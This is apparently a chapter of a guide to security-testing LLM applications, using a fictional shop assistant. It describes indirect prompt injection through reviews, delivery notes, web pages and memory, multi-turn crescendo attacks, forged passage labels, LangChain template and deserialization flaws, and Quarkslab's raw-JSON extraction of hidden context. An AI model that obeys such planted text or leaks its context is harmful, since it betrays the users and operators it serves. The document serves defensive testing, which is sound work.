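| Attachment | Upload a file from a customer's account | The extracted text includes the instruction |
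| Product review | Submit it through the review form | Retrieval returns the passage |
| Web page | Publish it on a test site and ask about that page | The result of `fetch_page` includes it |
| Delivery note | Enter it at checkout | `get_order` returns the note |
| Mail company's server | Put it in a tool description or result on a test copy of the server | The text reaches the context |
| Memory, if the assistant has one | Save it in an ordinary conversation | A later session loads it |

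The delivery note is easy to miss because it looks like the customer's own data. If customer B writes an instruction there and a staff member later asks the assistant about B's order, the instruction enters a conversation that has staff rights. The staff member is allowed to open the order, so the application has not mixed up any accounts.

Pasting a hostile review straight into the model's context is quicker than posting one, but it skips moderation, text extraction, the splitting of documents into passages, and search. The test can then overstate or understate the risk, because splitting may cut an instruction in half and make it harmless, while text extraction may pick up words that a human moderator could not see. The AI Exchange therefore recommends sending the document through the real pipeline and confirming that retrieval returns it before testing whether the model acts on it. It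 also recommends giving the tester only the access an attacker would realistically have.

The AI Exchange suggests placing attacks in less relevant documents as well as in the best match for the question, because the software that ranks search results can bring up unexpected passages. It also suggests forging a passage's source, author or date to see whether the system then treats the text as more trustworthy. In the shop, B could choose "Customer Support Team" as a display name for reviews. If the application copies that name into the context next to the review, the model may give the review more weight.

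The planted instruction should call for a harmless action that leaves a trace. Fetching a page from a server the tester controls, with a canary in the page's address, is a good choice. The test should run on a copy of the shop with invented orders, because a hostile review on the live site could affect a real customer's conversation.

The tester should also log how far each attempt gets. Moderation may delete the review, search may not return it, the model may ignore it, or the tool handler may refuse the call. No harm occurs in any of these cases, but if moderation or search kept the text out, the tester has learned nothing about the model's resistance. If the handler refused a call, the model had already followed the planted instruction.

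Suppose the tester asks 200 ordinary questions about kettles. The planted review enters the context in 40 of them, and in 10 of those the assistant makes the forbidden request and the handler carries it out. The attack success rate is 10/200, or 5%, across all questions, and 10/40, or 25%, across the 40 where the model received the review. An attacker who writes a review that matches more questions can raise the first figure towards the second, so the report needs both.

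### Single messages and long conversations

The AI Exchange advises running single-turn and multi-turn tests separately, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it. It warns that safety constraints that hold on the first turn may fail by the tenth or later. In a crescendo attack, the attacker moves towards the forbidden request in small steps.

A long conversation can make an assistant more likely to comply with a forbidden request, either because of its length or because the earlier messages build up to the request. A tester can separate these effects with three sets of runs. In the first, the forbidden request comes in the first message. In the second, it comes in the tenth, after nine harmless questions about kettles. In the third, it also comes in the tenth, but the nine earlier messages lead up to it gradually. If the second set fails more often than the first, length alone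 makes a difference. If only the third does, the gradual approach is responsible. Every run has to begin with a new conversation, an empty memory and the original order data, so that one attack doesn't affect the next.

Indirect attacks need multi-turn tests as well. A staff member might ask for a summary of recent reviews, get a good one, and two questions later ask the assistant to email a customer. The planted review is still in the context and may change the email. A test that stops after the summary would record the attack as unsuccessful. The oracle should therefore keep running until the session ends, and into the next session if the assistant has a memory.

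A few runs should also cover unusual conditions. The AI Exchange lists a nearly full context, tool errors and half-finished tasks. The shop's tester can easily produce all three with long test pages and a `get_order` handler that returns an error on command.

### Judging by what happened

An assistant can apologise and decline after it has emailed the data, or announce a refund that the handler refused. The pass/fail check for an injection test should therefore use the refund ledger, the outgoing mail and the log of the tester's own server, and treat the reply as supporting evidence at most. Ordinary monitoring is unlikely to help. RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026) points out that most detection looks for errors, retries and malformed output, but a model following a planted instruction produces a fluent, confident answer.

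Testers learn more by recording separately whether the model requested the forbidden action and whether the action took place. If B's review leads the model to request a refund in 30 of 100 runs and the handler refuses all 30, the forbidden outcome never occurred. But the shop now knows that only the handler stopped those refunds, and that a mistake in the handler's next release would be expensive.

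Benign controls show how much a defence interferes with normal use. Customer A must still be able to get a legitimate refund, and a summary of reviews must still include an honest complaint. The courier's page is a particularly good control because an assistant that ignores every instruction in retrieved text would resist all the attacks on this channel but could not book A's new delivery.

Whether a successful attack counts as a test failure depends on its harm and likelihood. The AI Exchange advises testers to assume that attackers already know the attack texts, which makes a direct attack likely wherever the attacker can write to the input. The likelihood of an indirect attack depends on whether the attacker can get the text into the data unnoticed. Anyone can post a review in the shop, but planting text on the courier's tracking page may require breaking into the courier's website first.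 The guide still warns against dismissing a severe outcome just because it seldom occurred in testing.

### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates safety

Many testers begin with a public collection of attack texts. This catches careless mistakes quickly, but a good score is weak evidence of safety. Filter vendors and model developers can train on the same collection, so a product may recognise the exact wording and little else. The collection also contains nothing specific to the shop, such as a delivery note or a false claim about a damage check.

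An attacker, moreover, needs only one success. Suppose each variation of an attack has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 variations works is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

A tester who tried one variation would probably have seen nothing. In practice, variations of the same idea tend to fail together, which lowers the figure, but an attacker who learns from each failure does better than one who tries variations blindly.

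Such an attacker is adaptive, meaning they change the attack in response to the defence. In the shop, an attacker who writes stored content can do this without seeing the replies in other people's conversations, because they can test the content in their own. Customer B posts a review, asks the assistant about the product from B's own account, and rewrites the review until the attack works. B then leaves the review for a staff member to find.

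The AI Exchange recommends testing variations such as synonyms, different encodings and changed formatting to see how easily an attacker can evade detection. It considers good results only limited reassurance, because tools that produce variations are widely available and some robustness deters only attackers who make no effort. Wilson's assessment in ReversingLabs is that developers keep making their models more resistant, but attackers are improving their techniques faster. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (August 2026) reported that a researcher had used planted text to make the Grok assistant leak users' data. The text got past checks designed to scan input as static text.

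In an adaptive test, the wording changes but the attacker position and the forbidden outcome stay fixed. The tester, or a program acting as the attacker, uses details of how the defence works and whatever feedback the real attacker would see, within a stated limit of, say, 500 attempts. The report gives this limit and the number of attempts before the first success. The tester then runs the successful text again in fresh conversations to estimate its success rate, because the best of 500 attempts may have succeeded partly by luck.

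Respan sells software that profiles the target, changes tactics after a refusal, and grades each attempt as refused, partial or successful. The company says the resulting score summarises "one run against one scope with one budget", so a strong score means only that the run confirmed no severe problem within those limits.

The same caution applies to the injection rates that model developers publish in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A rate of 1% could mean that one attempt in a hundred succeeded, or that at least one of many attempts succeeded for one attack goal in a hundred. The second is a much stronger result for the defence. The reader also needs to know whether the attacker adapted, whether the injected text arrived in a message or a tool result, and whether filters outside the model were on. Even a carefully measured rate describes the developer's test application.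 The shop has different tools and a different system prompt, so the published rate can help it choose between models but cannot replace its own tests.

### OWASP's ranking, and whether prompt injection deserves first place

OWASP published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on August 3, 2026. Respan's comparison with the 2025 edition shows that only the first two entries kept their places. The last column shows how each risk applies to the shop.

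| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | A review causes a refund |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Customer B receives A's address |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The assistant can refund any amount without approval |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A downloaded model is not the one its publisher released |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data used to train the model |
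| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | One question runs up a large bill |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Staff act on an invented return policy |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | A customer extracts the fraud rules |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | A search over stored documents returns another customer's notes |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | The staff page runs code contained in a reply |

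A finding labelled only "LLM06" is ambiguous because the numbering changed. The label meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and now means unbounded consumption, so testers should include the year. The list has a companion, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, announced in December 2025. OWASP advises reading both because many real incidents involve a model that is a component of an application and also acts through tools.

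Earlier editions relied on the judgment of practitioners. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for the project's classifiers to assign a category. According to ReversingLabs, the final ranking gives the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. The project leaders did not want a single noisy year of data to overturn a consensus. OWASP's better-known Top 10 for web applications does nearly the reverse. It orders its categories by the data, then reserves two of the ten places for risks from a community survey, as Primeau (2026) describes.

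RockCyber places prompt injection first in the vote but twelfth in the incident record, so incident counts alone would have kept it off the list. The weights alone do not explain how it stayed on top. In a weighted average of the two positions, prompt injection would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, and a risk placed second by both measures would rank above it with a score of 2. The project presumably combined scores instead of positions, in which case the size of prompt injection's lead in the vote mattered a good deal. That lead may come from few people, since RockCyber describes the expert side of the comparison as a survey of roughly 29 practitioners, although OWASP credits hundreds of experts with developing the list.

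OWASP attributes the low count to strong defences. In the passage Coker quotes, "teams fight injection hard", so fewer clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk. Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, likewise told ReversingLabs the low number is a sign that the defences are working.

This may be true, but the incident record cannot confirm it, because a risk that practitioners overrate would produce the same low count. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet Coker notes that the vote and the incidents correspond closely for sensitive information disclosure, so effort alone evidently doesn't keep a risk out of the databases. The explanation also seems to conflict with OWASP's own advice to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences, though the two are compatible if injections often succeed but limits on the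 tools prevent serious harm. Showing that would require counting attempts as well as incidents.

Another explanation, from RockCyber, is that the databases count the wrong kind of thing. An entry in CVE, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes a particular flaw in a particular version of a product. Prompt injection often can't be tied to a version or fixed with a patch, and sometimes no vendor agrees that anything is broken. This argument is weaker for the AI-harm database, which does not depend on product versions, but classification could still hide some cases there. If a planted review causes a leak of addresses, the public report may mention only the leak. The 1,075 incidents with too little detail to classify could also include some caused by injections that nobody identified.

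The argument that prompt injection is overrated rests on the incident count, the small survey and the fact that many current models resist simple attacks, as six of the seven did with TicketOracle's planted review. Demonstrations like the one against Grok show that attacks on widely used products still work, but they don't show how often criminals use them. RockCyber also measures agreement between the vote and the record with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa is 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to a moderate amount. Undercounting seems the most likely main reason for the gap, because the databases are poorly suited to recording this kind of attack, but nobody has measured the size of the undercount.

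RockCyber advises spending first where the vote and the incidents agree, then adjusting for one's own exposure. They agree on sensitive information disclosure and, according to Respan, on excessive agency, which helps explain why that risk rose from sixth place to third. Larry Maccherone of Lumenize objects to the emphasis on excessive agency. He told ReversingLabs that a system needs considerable freedom to find and fix its own faults, and that more approval steps will not make an agent secure.

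His objection is somewhat convincing for an agent that maintains software, but much less so for a shop assistant that pays refunds. In the shop, an ownership check in `get_order` and a limit in `refund_order` protect customers whether the bad request comes from a planted review, a model's mistake or a customer's lie. The shop should build and test those two controls first, regardless of where prompt injection belongs in the ranking.

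## How orchestration frameworks assemble the context

A hostile product review can influence the model only after some code copies it into the context. In many LLM applications, an orchestration framework does this, and the application's developers may never have looked at the text it sends to the model. LangChain is one of the most widely used frameworks. The security company Cyata (2025) cited about 847 million downloads for it.

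When customer A asks about order 1042, the shop's framework fills in the system prompt from a template and adds the other parts of the context one by one, including any memories. If the context is too long for the model, the framework cuts part of it. During this process, untrusted text can end up in the wrong place, and the cut can remove a rule.

### Capturing the context

The central check is to capture the exact context sent to the model and mark the origin of every part. The stub that stands in for the model provider already records the final request. The framework's own trace is less reliable, because code that runs later may still change the text. The tester plants a different canary in every place that feeds the context, asks an ordinary question, and notes the role under which each canary arrives. In the shop, a first capture might look like this:

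| Part of the context | Who can write it | Role in the request |
|---|---|---|
| Standing rules | The shop's developers | System |
| Customer's display name | Customer A | System |
| Description of `send_email` | The mail company | Tool definition |
| Remembered preference | The model, after an earlier conversation | System |
| Earlier messages | Customer A and the model | User and assistant |
| Help article and review | Shop staff and customer B | User, just before the question |
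| New question | Customer A | User |
| Result of `get_order` | The order database, including A's delivery note | Tool |

This capture contains three findings. Customer A can write into a system message through the display name, and so can anyone who influences the memory. B's review arrives under the user role, so it carries the same authority as A's own question. A simple oracle catches the first two, which are the worst, by failing the test if a system message contains a canary from any place that customers or outsiders can write to.

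The shop needs to treat the mail company's tool description differently, because the provider may put it in the system message whatever the shop does. The shop can keep an approved copy and prevent its application from starting if the description has changed.

Canaries stop working when a model rewrites the text, for example to summarize old messages. In that case the application itself has to record where the text came from, and it should trust a summary no more than the least trusted text that went into it. The capture also ends when the request reaches the provider, so only a team that runs its own model can record the final sequence of tokens.

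Origin labels are useful to the tester, but they do not guarantee that the model treats text according to its label. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that the style of a text can outweigh its label. The researchers wrapped identical web text in the markers for five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) and trained a classifier to tell from a model's internal state which role's markers surrounded a given token. Because the text was identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then applied it to a conversation about gardening that included the model's reasoning. On average, the classifier gave the reasoning tokens an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the entire conversation was marked as user text.

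The same team asked agents to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The plain command succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model but one, where it reached 26%. When the researchers added forged reasoning in the model's own style, the rate rose to between 56% and 70%. In another comparison, rewording such forgeries to remove the style while keeping the argument cut their success from 61% to 10%. The tested models, including the GPT-5 family, date from 2025, so these rates don't describe current models. The results still give testers a reason to include planted text that imitates the application's own notices, even if the capture shows every passage under the right role.

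### Templates and role markers

A template is text with named placeholders, such as `{customer_name}`, that the framework replaces with values. Developers often put a customer's name into the system prompt so that the assistant can greet the customer. If the shop allows display names of several hundred characters, B can put an instruction in the name, and the model receives it as part of the developer's text. The developer can put the name in a user message instead, and the shop can limit its length.

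An application can also leak data by evaluating a template twice. For example, it may insert B's review into a template and later treat the result as a new template. If the review contains `{staff_note}` and a variable of that name exists, the second pass replaces the placeholder with the staff note. B can then read the note by asking the assistant to quote the review. The leak requires no unusual behavior from the model, and an injection filter would find no instruction in the review.

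The consequences are worse with a template language that can run code. LangChain's template class supports one called Jinja2, and Cyata warns that rendering a Jinja2 template can run arbitrary Python. In *Achieving remote code execution in LangSmith Playground using unsafe template formatting*, the security researcher 0xn3va describes sending a Jinja2 template to LangChain's online tool for trying out prompts and getting the rendered result back, a first step towards running code on the server. Microsoft's Prompty, which keeps prompts in files, had a related flaw, CVE-2026-73299. Antipov (2026) reports in *10 из 10 по CVSS* that a malicious prompt file could run code in the application's process, and that the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

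To test for double evaluation, the tester defines a harmless variable whose value is a canary, then writes its placeholder into a chat message, a display name, a review and a tool result. The stub's record should contain the placeholder exactly as written. If it contains the canary, the application has evaluated untrusted text. As a benign control, the tester also checks that a customer who pastes a message with curly brackets gets a normal answer.

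After the framework fills in the templates, software converts the list of messages into a single sequence, with special markers showing where each role begins. Most providers do this on their own servers. A team that runs its own model may do it in application code, and if that code just joins strings, a customer who types the characters of a marker may create a real one. The tester should put the model's marker text into a message and a review, then inspect the tokens to confirm that the text was treated as ordinary characters.

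Role markers can also leak from the model's output into the text of the assistant's message. In a LangChain forum thread, *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a developer posted a transcript in which the assistant's message shows a request to search a manual as plain text, with its role markers. If an application stores such a message and sends it back with the next question, it puts marker text into its own context even without an attacker.

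### History that no longer fits

Suppose the shop's model accepts 16,000 tokens. The system prompt and tool definitions take 4,000, and the framework reserves 2,000 for the reply, which leaves 10,000 for everything else. Customer B pastes in a 7,000-token document and asks about a 6,000-token web page, so the context is now 3,000 tokens too long. A framework that removes the oldest text first will start with the system prompt unless the developers have configured it to keep the prompt.

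Many applications keep the system prompt when the context fills up, but they are more likely to lose a restriction added later, such as a message from the application noting that B failed an identity check. B can cause this loss on purpose by making the conversation longer. Facts like the failed check belong in the session record, where the refund handler can read them however full the context is.

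The tester plants a canary in each rule and each status message, makes `fetch_page` return increasingly long pages, and notes when each canary disappears from the stub's record. Some frameworks summarise old messages instead of dropping them. The summary may also leave out the rule. If the application inserts the summary as a system message, B's earlier words gain the authority of a system message.

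### Retrieved passages, forged labels and stale copies

A framework usually labels each retrieved passage with its source and adds a delimiter to mark where the passage ends. The OWASP AI Exchange treats this formatting as a separate layer of a penetration test, in which testers examine how the application labels and delimits passages and whether the template distinguishes them from trusted instructions.

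B can attack the wrapping by writing a review that contains the closing delimiter, followed by a new label that names the shop's returns policy as the source. Unless the code escapes the delimiter, the rest of the review appears to be a separate passage written by the shop. A tester can easily detect this by counting source labels, without having to interpret the review. If the search returned four passages and the captured context contains five labels, one of them is forged.

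When staff delete a help article, the website stops showing it, but the assistant may still read a copy from the search index or from a cache of recent search results. The AI Exchange recommends checking that a deletion, a correction or a new access restriction takes effect in both. This matters most to the shop after an attack, when a moderator who removes B's hostile review may believe the problem is over while the assistant continues to read the review from the index.

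The tester creates an article with a canary, confirms that retrieval returns it, and deletes it in the normal way. The tester then queries the index directly, repeats the earlier question in case the cache answers it, and reopens an old conversation that included the article. The report should state how long each copy survived, because a one-minute delay and a one-month delay call for different responses. Other articles should still be retrievable after the deletion.

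The index also holds embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage. The AI Exchange advises testers to try reconstructing the source text from them, as someone with a stolen backup might. If a confidential document's text is deleted but its embeddings are kept, some of the content may therefore still be recoverable.

### Memory as a delayed route

When an assistant has memory, text saved in one session can affect another. Suppose the shop's staff share an assistant that saves useful facts about products. On Monday a staff member asks it to summarise the reviews of a kettle. In one review, B claims that the manufacturer has admitted a fault and that refunds no longer require a photo of the damage. The assistant saves this as a note. On Tuesday a moderator deletes the review. On Friday B reports a broken kettle, the application loads the note into a different staff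 member's session, and the assistant recommends a refund without asking for a photo.

Friday's log contains a note in the assistant's own words but no hostile text. Whoever investigates the refund will have trouble connecting it to a review that no longer exists. The assistant wrote the note during ordinary work, so B did not need to forge a write to the memory through another website.

A test of this route needs at least two sessions. In the first, the tester lets the assistant read the planted review and checks whether a note appears in the memory store. In the second, the tester asks a related question and uses the capture to see whether the note arrives and under which role. It makes sense to check whether the refund happened only after these steps. Repeating the second session with an empty memory shows whether the note caused the refund.

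The model's rewording may remove the canary, so the application needs the record of each memory's origin that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend. The record should include the session and the identifiers of the documents in the context at the time. When somebody deletes a source, the application can then delete or review the notes that came from it, and the tester should check that it does. The application must still keep a genuine preference that A asked the assistant to remember.

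### CVE-2025-68664: data read back as an object

Frameworks store and reload messages, search results and logs. To store an object, a program serializes it, or converts it to text such as JSON. To reload the object, the program deserializes the text, or converts it back. LangChain marks its own serialized objects with a reserved key, `lc`. Ordinary data may contain the same key, so the function that writes the text has to escape that data, wrapping it so that the function that reads the text does not turn it into an object.

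LangChain's writing functions, `dumps()` and `dumpd()`, lacked a safeguard. *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), GitHub's advisory for CVE-2025-68664, explains that a user's data could go in as a plain dictionary (a set of named values) and come back from the reading functions as a LangChain object. An application could be vulnerable even if it loaded only text it had written itself.

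A model's response can include fields for additional data next to the reply, and prompt injection can influence their contents. Some of LangChain's streaming functions serialized and deserialized those fields in normal operation, so an attacker didn't need access to the stored text. GitHub calls this the most common attack route and lists twelve ways an application could be exposed, including message history, caches and document stores.

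The most serious result was the theft of secrets. By default, the reading function could fill in a value from the server's environment variables, where developers often keep API keys. If that value then entered the conversation, the attacker might be able to read it in a reply. Cyata, whose researcher reported the flaw, also found a way to steal secrets without seeing any replies. One of the permitted classes sent a web request as soon as the program created an instance of it, and the attacker could choose the destination and attach a secret.

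The attacker could create only objects from approved packages. Cyata found no way to run code through loading alone, but code could run if the application later rendered a loaded Jinja2 template. The missing step had gone unnoticed for two and a half years, partly because auditors tend to examine the function that reads data rather than the one that writes it.

Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of the `langchain-core` package, released in December 2025, escape the reserved key. By default, their reading functions also now accept a shorter list of classes, no longer take secrets from the environment, and block Jinja2 templates. The JavaScript version of LangChain had a closely related flaw, described in *CVE-2025-68665 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

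An application that stopped updating there is still exposed to a similar problem. GitHub's *LangChain vulnerable to unsafe deserialization of attacker-controlled objects* (2026), published in May, covers CVE-2026-44843. Some older LangChain functions still loaded data with the broadest list of permitted classes, and a second bug let attackers bypass the new escaping. An attacker could get a forged message, even a system message, saved in the chat history, and it would then enter later contexts. The fixed versions are 0.3.85 and 1.3.3, and LangChain is retiring the older functions. Applications that reduce user input to a plain string before passing it to LangChain are unlikely to be exposed, which is another reason for the shop's chat endpoint to accept only plain strings.

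A tester can check the whole round trip without extracting real secrets. On a test server, the tester sets an environment variable to a canary, sends harmless data containing the reserved key through every route that accepts structured values, and reloads the conversation. The data should come back unchanged. The test fails if the application produces a framework object or if the canary appears in the stub's record, a response or an outgoing request. Cyata also advises checking which version of `langchain-core` is installed, since other LangChain packages depend on it.

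### Quarkslab's red-team exercise

In the LangChain flaw, software leaked the secrets, but the security company Quarkslab got a customer's support assistant to reveal much of its hidden context in ordinary replies. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026), published on November 26, describes the exercise. The red team, a group of testers acting as attackers, worked in the customer's pre-production environment. They identified the framework as LangChain because a prefix in the assistant's answers matched the run identifiers that LangChain assigns.

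The team made more than 200 attempts, and the first 129 failed. Some of these mixed a question about the assistant into a legitimate request, and others used disguised text, role-play, fake debugging records or invented tool results, but all of them asked the assistant to reveal something about itself. It refused or leaked nothing.

The team then began asking for a raw output format instead of information about the assistant. The first such request failed too, but attempt 131 produced a leak. By the end, the testers had obtained:

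- the structure of the router, the component that passes each question to a specialised agent, and of the agents behind it
- tool calls with their arguments
- retrieved documents with their metadata, including internal procedures for support staff
- the output of the safety classifier, a model that flags risky messages.

They never obtained the system prompt. A tester who had made prompt extraction the only forbidden outcome would have passed this assistant.

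The team used PyRIT, an open-source testing tool, to send series of prompts and longer conversations. The team then repeated the promising requests by hand in fresh sessions until they worked reliably. Once the technique was clear, a small script was enough to collect the knowledge base topic by topic.

To protect the customer, El Yadini based the article's examples on a laboratory version of the system, built around an invented health insurer, MediFail Health. The laboratory system has a router, five agents, four tools, a safety classifier, a protective rule in the system prompt, and four fictional procedures in its knowledge base. Its message endpoint deliberately returns the model's output unchanged. Quarkslab did not know which model the customer used, so the laboratory system runs on GPT-4.1 mini. It answers a question about an insurance claim in prose, but returns the tool's unedited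 output when the same question includes a request for raw JSON.

El Yadini states that the laboratory shows the mechanism, not the engagement's success rates. It also can't show how common the weakness is, because its builder designed it that way. The 129 failures and the list of leaks come from a single target, the customer's assistant. Even so, the failures show that a high test count can be misleading. They were variations on one idea, so they gave little evidence about requests that never mentioned the assistant.

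According to El Yadini, the rule in the system prompt guards against certain questions but does not check the answer. A customer who asks about a claim and wants the answer as JSON has asked nothing suspicious. El Yadini does not blame LangChain. LangChain describes its router design as sending a query to specialised agents and combining their results into one response. The application must decide which of those results the final model should receive and what may leave the server.

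A model can also invent a plausible tool call when someone asks for one. A tester with access to the application should compare each apparent leak with the captured context. Without that access, the best available check is to repeat the request in fresh sessions, because invented details tend to change between runs.

The shop can add this technique to its tests by asking ordinary questions about an order and varying only the requested format. The oracle searches the replies for internal field names and for canaries from the staff note, the fraud score and an unpublished article. In the benign control, customer A asks for the order's status and delivery date as a table and receives the table.

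### Filtering the output or keeping secrets out

El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. A filter has a clear advantage over another rule in the system prompt because it checks the output regardless of how the attacker asked. The shop's existing list of permitted response fields would not have stopped this kind of leak, because the raw JSON would sit inside `reply`, a permitted field, and a schema that only requires text there would accept it.

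But a filter that matches text, like a search for canaries, can miss content that the model has reworded. It works well for an API key or a document number and poorly for a staff procedure.

The filter also has to cover every output channel. The security company Praetorian tested an assistant that could give only fixed replies in its chat window but could fill in a form for the user. The testers tried to make it write the system prompt into the form fields. In the shop, a secret could leak through the text of an email or a URL passed to `fetch_page`.

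Hidden reasoning has also leaked data. Some providers return a model's reasoning to the application as encrypted text, which the application sends back with the next request. Schneier (2026), in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, reproduces the summary of a study that found that these blocks could be reused across users, sessions and models of the same provider. The researchers passed blocks to a weaker model and made it write out their contents. From 315,320 blocks that developers had unknowingly published in session logs, they recovered 182 credentials and 367 pieces of personal information. A filter on the visible replies would have caught none of those credentials. The researchers could also hide instructions inside a block, where nobody reading the log would see them. Willison quotes them as saying that the attacks stopped working after they informed the providers.

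The fraud score should be kept out of the context, because a secret that isn't there cannot leak through any of these channels. Much of what Quarkslab extracted probably didn't have to be in the context either. Application code can act on a safety classifier's verdict without passing it to the model that writes the reply, and that model rarely needs the other agents' configuration. API keys belong in the tool handlers, which can use them without returning them to the model.

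This approach also has limits, because the assistant can't explain the returns policy without reading it, and it needs A's address if A asks where the parcel is going. For procedures, the shop can write a customer version it would be willing to publish, and keep the staff version in an index the customer assistant can't search.

El Yadini's "only" is therefore too strong. Removing unnecessary secrets should come first because a tester can confirm it from the captured context, without predicting what the model will do. Filtering is still worthwhile for the secrets that have to remain. Airbnb uses it as one of several layers, according to the QCon San Francisco talk announcement *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026). Airbnb's support assistant cleans the input with fixed rules, then runs classifiers on both the user's messages and the agent's drafts. The announcement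 gives no figures on how much each layer stops. The shop can test its own filter by having the stub return each remaining canary in prose, as raw JSON and in an encoded form, then checking which versions reach the browser.

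## Structured output and what validation proves

A schema can't keep a leaked record out of the `reply` field, but the shop still needs one because its code can't act reliably on output whose format keeps changing. Developers may wrongly assume that valid output is safe to act on.

### How providers make the output fit a schema

Developers used to ask for JSON in the prompt and repair whatever came back. JSON mode, which came later, makes the output parse but does not make it match a particular schema. OpenAI added schema support in 2024, announcing it in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, and Anthropic and Google now offer similar features.

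The usual method is constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the required format. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) describes two open-source tools that do this. Suppose the model has just produced `"amount":` and the schema requires a number next. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 60% to a quotation mark and 30% to `42`. A quotation mark would begin a text value, so the software sets its probability to zero, along with that of every other token that can't continue a valid object, and chooses from the rest. It repeats this for each token until the object is complete.

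The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next at each point, and uses it to determine which tokens to block. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that the company compiles this grammar when it first receives a schema and caches it for up to 24 hours after the last use. Anthropic also adds its own system prompt to describe the format, and the tester's stub can't record that prompt.

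For tool calls, developers have to turn on the guarantee with the `strict` setting. Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools per request and suggests that applications with many tools reserve the setting for the critical ones. One application can therefore have both strict and non-strict tools, so the tester should check the setting for each tool in the captured request.

### What the guarantee covers

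Constrained decoding controls syntax, field names, types and, with a small exception, the choice from a fixed list. It can't establish that a value is true or safe to use, or that the user is allowed to request the operation. Google's *Structured outputs* tells developers to validate values in their own application even when the JSON is syntactically correct. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* warns that the output can still contain mistakes.

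Chavan tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, the share of outputs that fitted the schema ranged from 78.6% to 100% across the models. With constraints, every output fitted. The constraints fully corrected one kind of error, in which two models had written a receipt's prices as text, but they did not correct a missing tool call. One task required two calls, a web search and an email, and the smallest model produced only the search. This incomplete answer was valid because the schema required at least one call, not both. Another model produced both calls and got full marks, although the body of its email was just "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

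*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measures format and correctness separately on a standard benchmark of tool calls. For the Llama and Mistral models, whose calls already had a valid format, adding the schema changed accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of calls with a valid format by 15.5 points but accuracy by only 5.5.

Larger models make fewer such mistakes, but they still make some. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents into JSON. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, scored 99.3% for fitting the schema and 79.8% for exact values. The second score exaggerates the problem, because "United States" was marked wrong where the answer was "American", and the researchers turned reasoning off where they could. Newer models would probably score higher, but a schema check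 would still miss any remaining errors, since a wrong nationality has the same type as a right one.

### Four checks, and a refund of ten times the price

Customer A reports that order 1042 arrived broken. The order cost $42.00, and the model produces these arguments for `refund_order`:

```json
{ "order_id": "1042", "amount": 420.00, "reason": "damaged" }
```

The object is perfectly valid. The model may have misplaced the decimal point, or someone may have planted the figure in a delivery note. The shop needs four separate checks, and only the third catches the error:

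| Check | Question | Result here | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Is this complete JSON? | Pass | The text |
| Schema | Are the fields and types right? | Pass | The schema |
| Sense | Does the refund fit this order? | Fail | The order's price and earlier refunds |
| Permission | May this user do this? | Pass | The session and the order's owner |

If customer B requested $42.00 for A's order, the first three checks would pass and the fourth would fail. Neither a permission check nor a sense check can therefore replace the other.

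A tester can set the stub to return a refund of $42.00 as the benign control, then refunds of $42.01, $420.00, zero and −$42.00. Another run should return two $30.00 refunds for the same order, each reasonable on its own. The oracle reads the refund ledger, and the log should show which check refused each request. If the schema rejects the negative amount, the sense check never runs, so the tester should also send that amount straight to the handler.

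A general maximum of $500 in the schema would not stop this refund, and providers treat such limits differently. OpenAI and Google support `minimum` and `maximum` for numbers, but Anthropic's API rejects a schema that contains them. Most of Anthropic's helper libraries remove the limit from the schema and write it into the field's description, where the model can read it but nothing enforces it. Some helpers then check the response against the original schema, but `transform_schema()` only returns the converted schema. A shop that moved from OpenAI to Anthropic using only that function could lose its $500 limit without seeing an error.

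The shop could also generate a schema for every conversation, listing A's order numbers as the only permitted values. That would slow the first request with each schema and put customer data in the provider's schema cache. Anthropic prohibits protected health information in schemas because cached schemas lack the protections that messages have. It is simpler for the handler to look up the order and compare the amounts.

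### Edge cases between the model and the handler

*The Constraint Tax* (2026) treats the model, prompt, decoding method, schema and validator as one system, because measuring any of them alone misses how they interact. Testers should do the same and repeat these tests after changing any part. The stub can produce each awkward response on demand, but a few runs against the real provider are still needed to check that the stub's responses look like the provider's.

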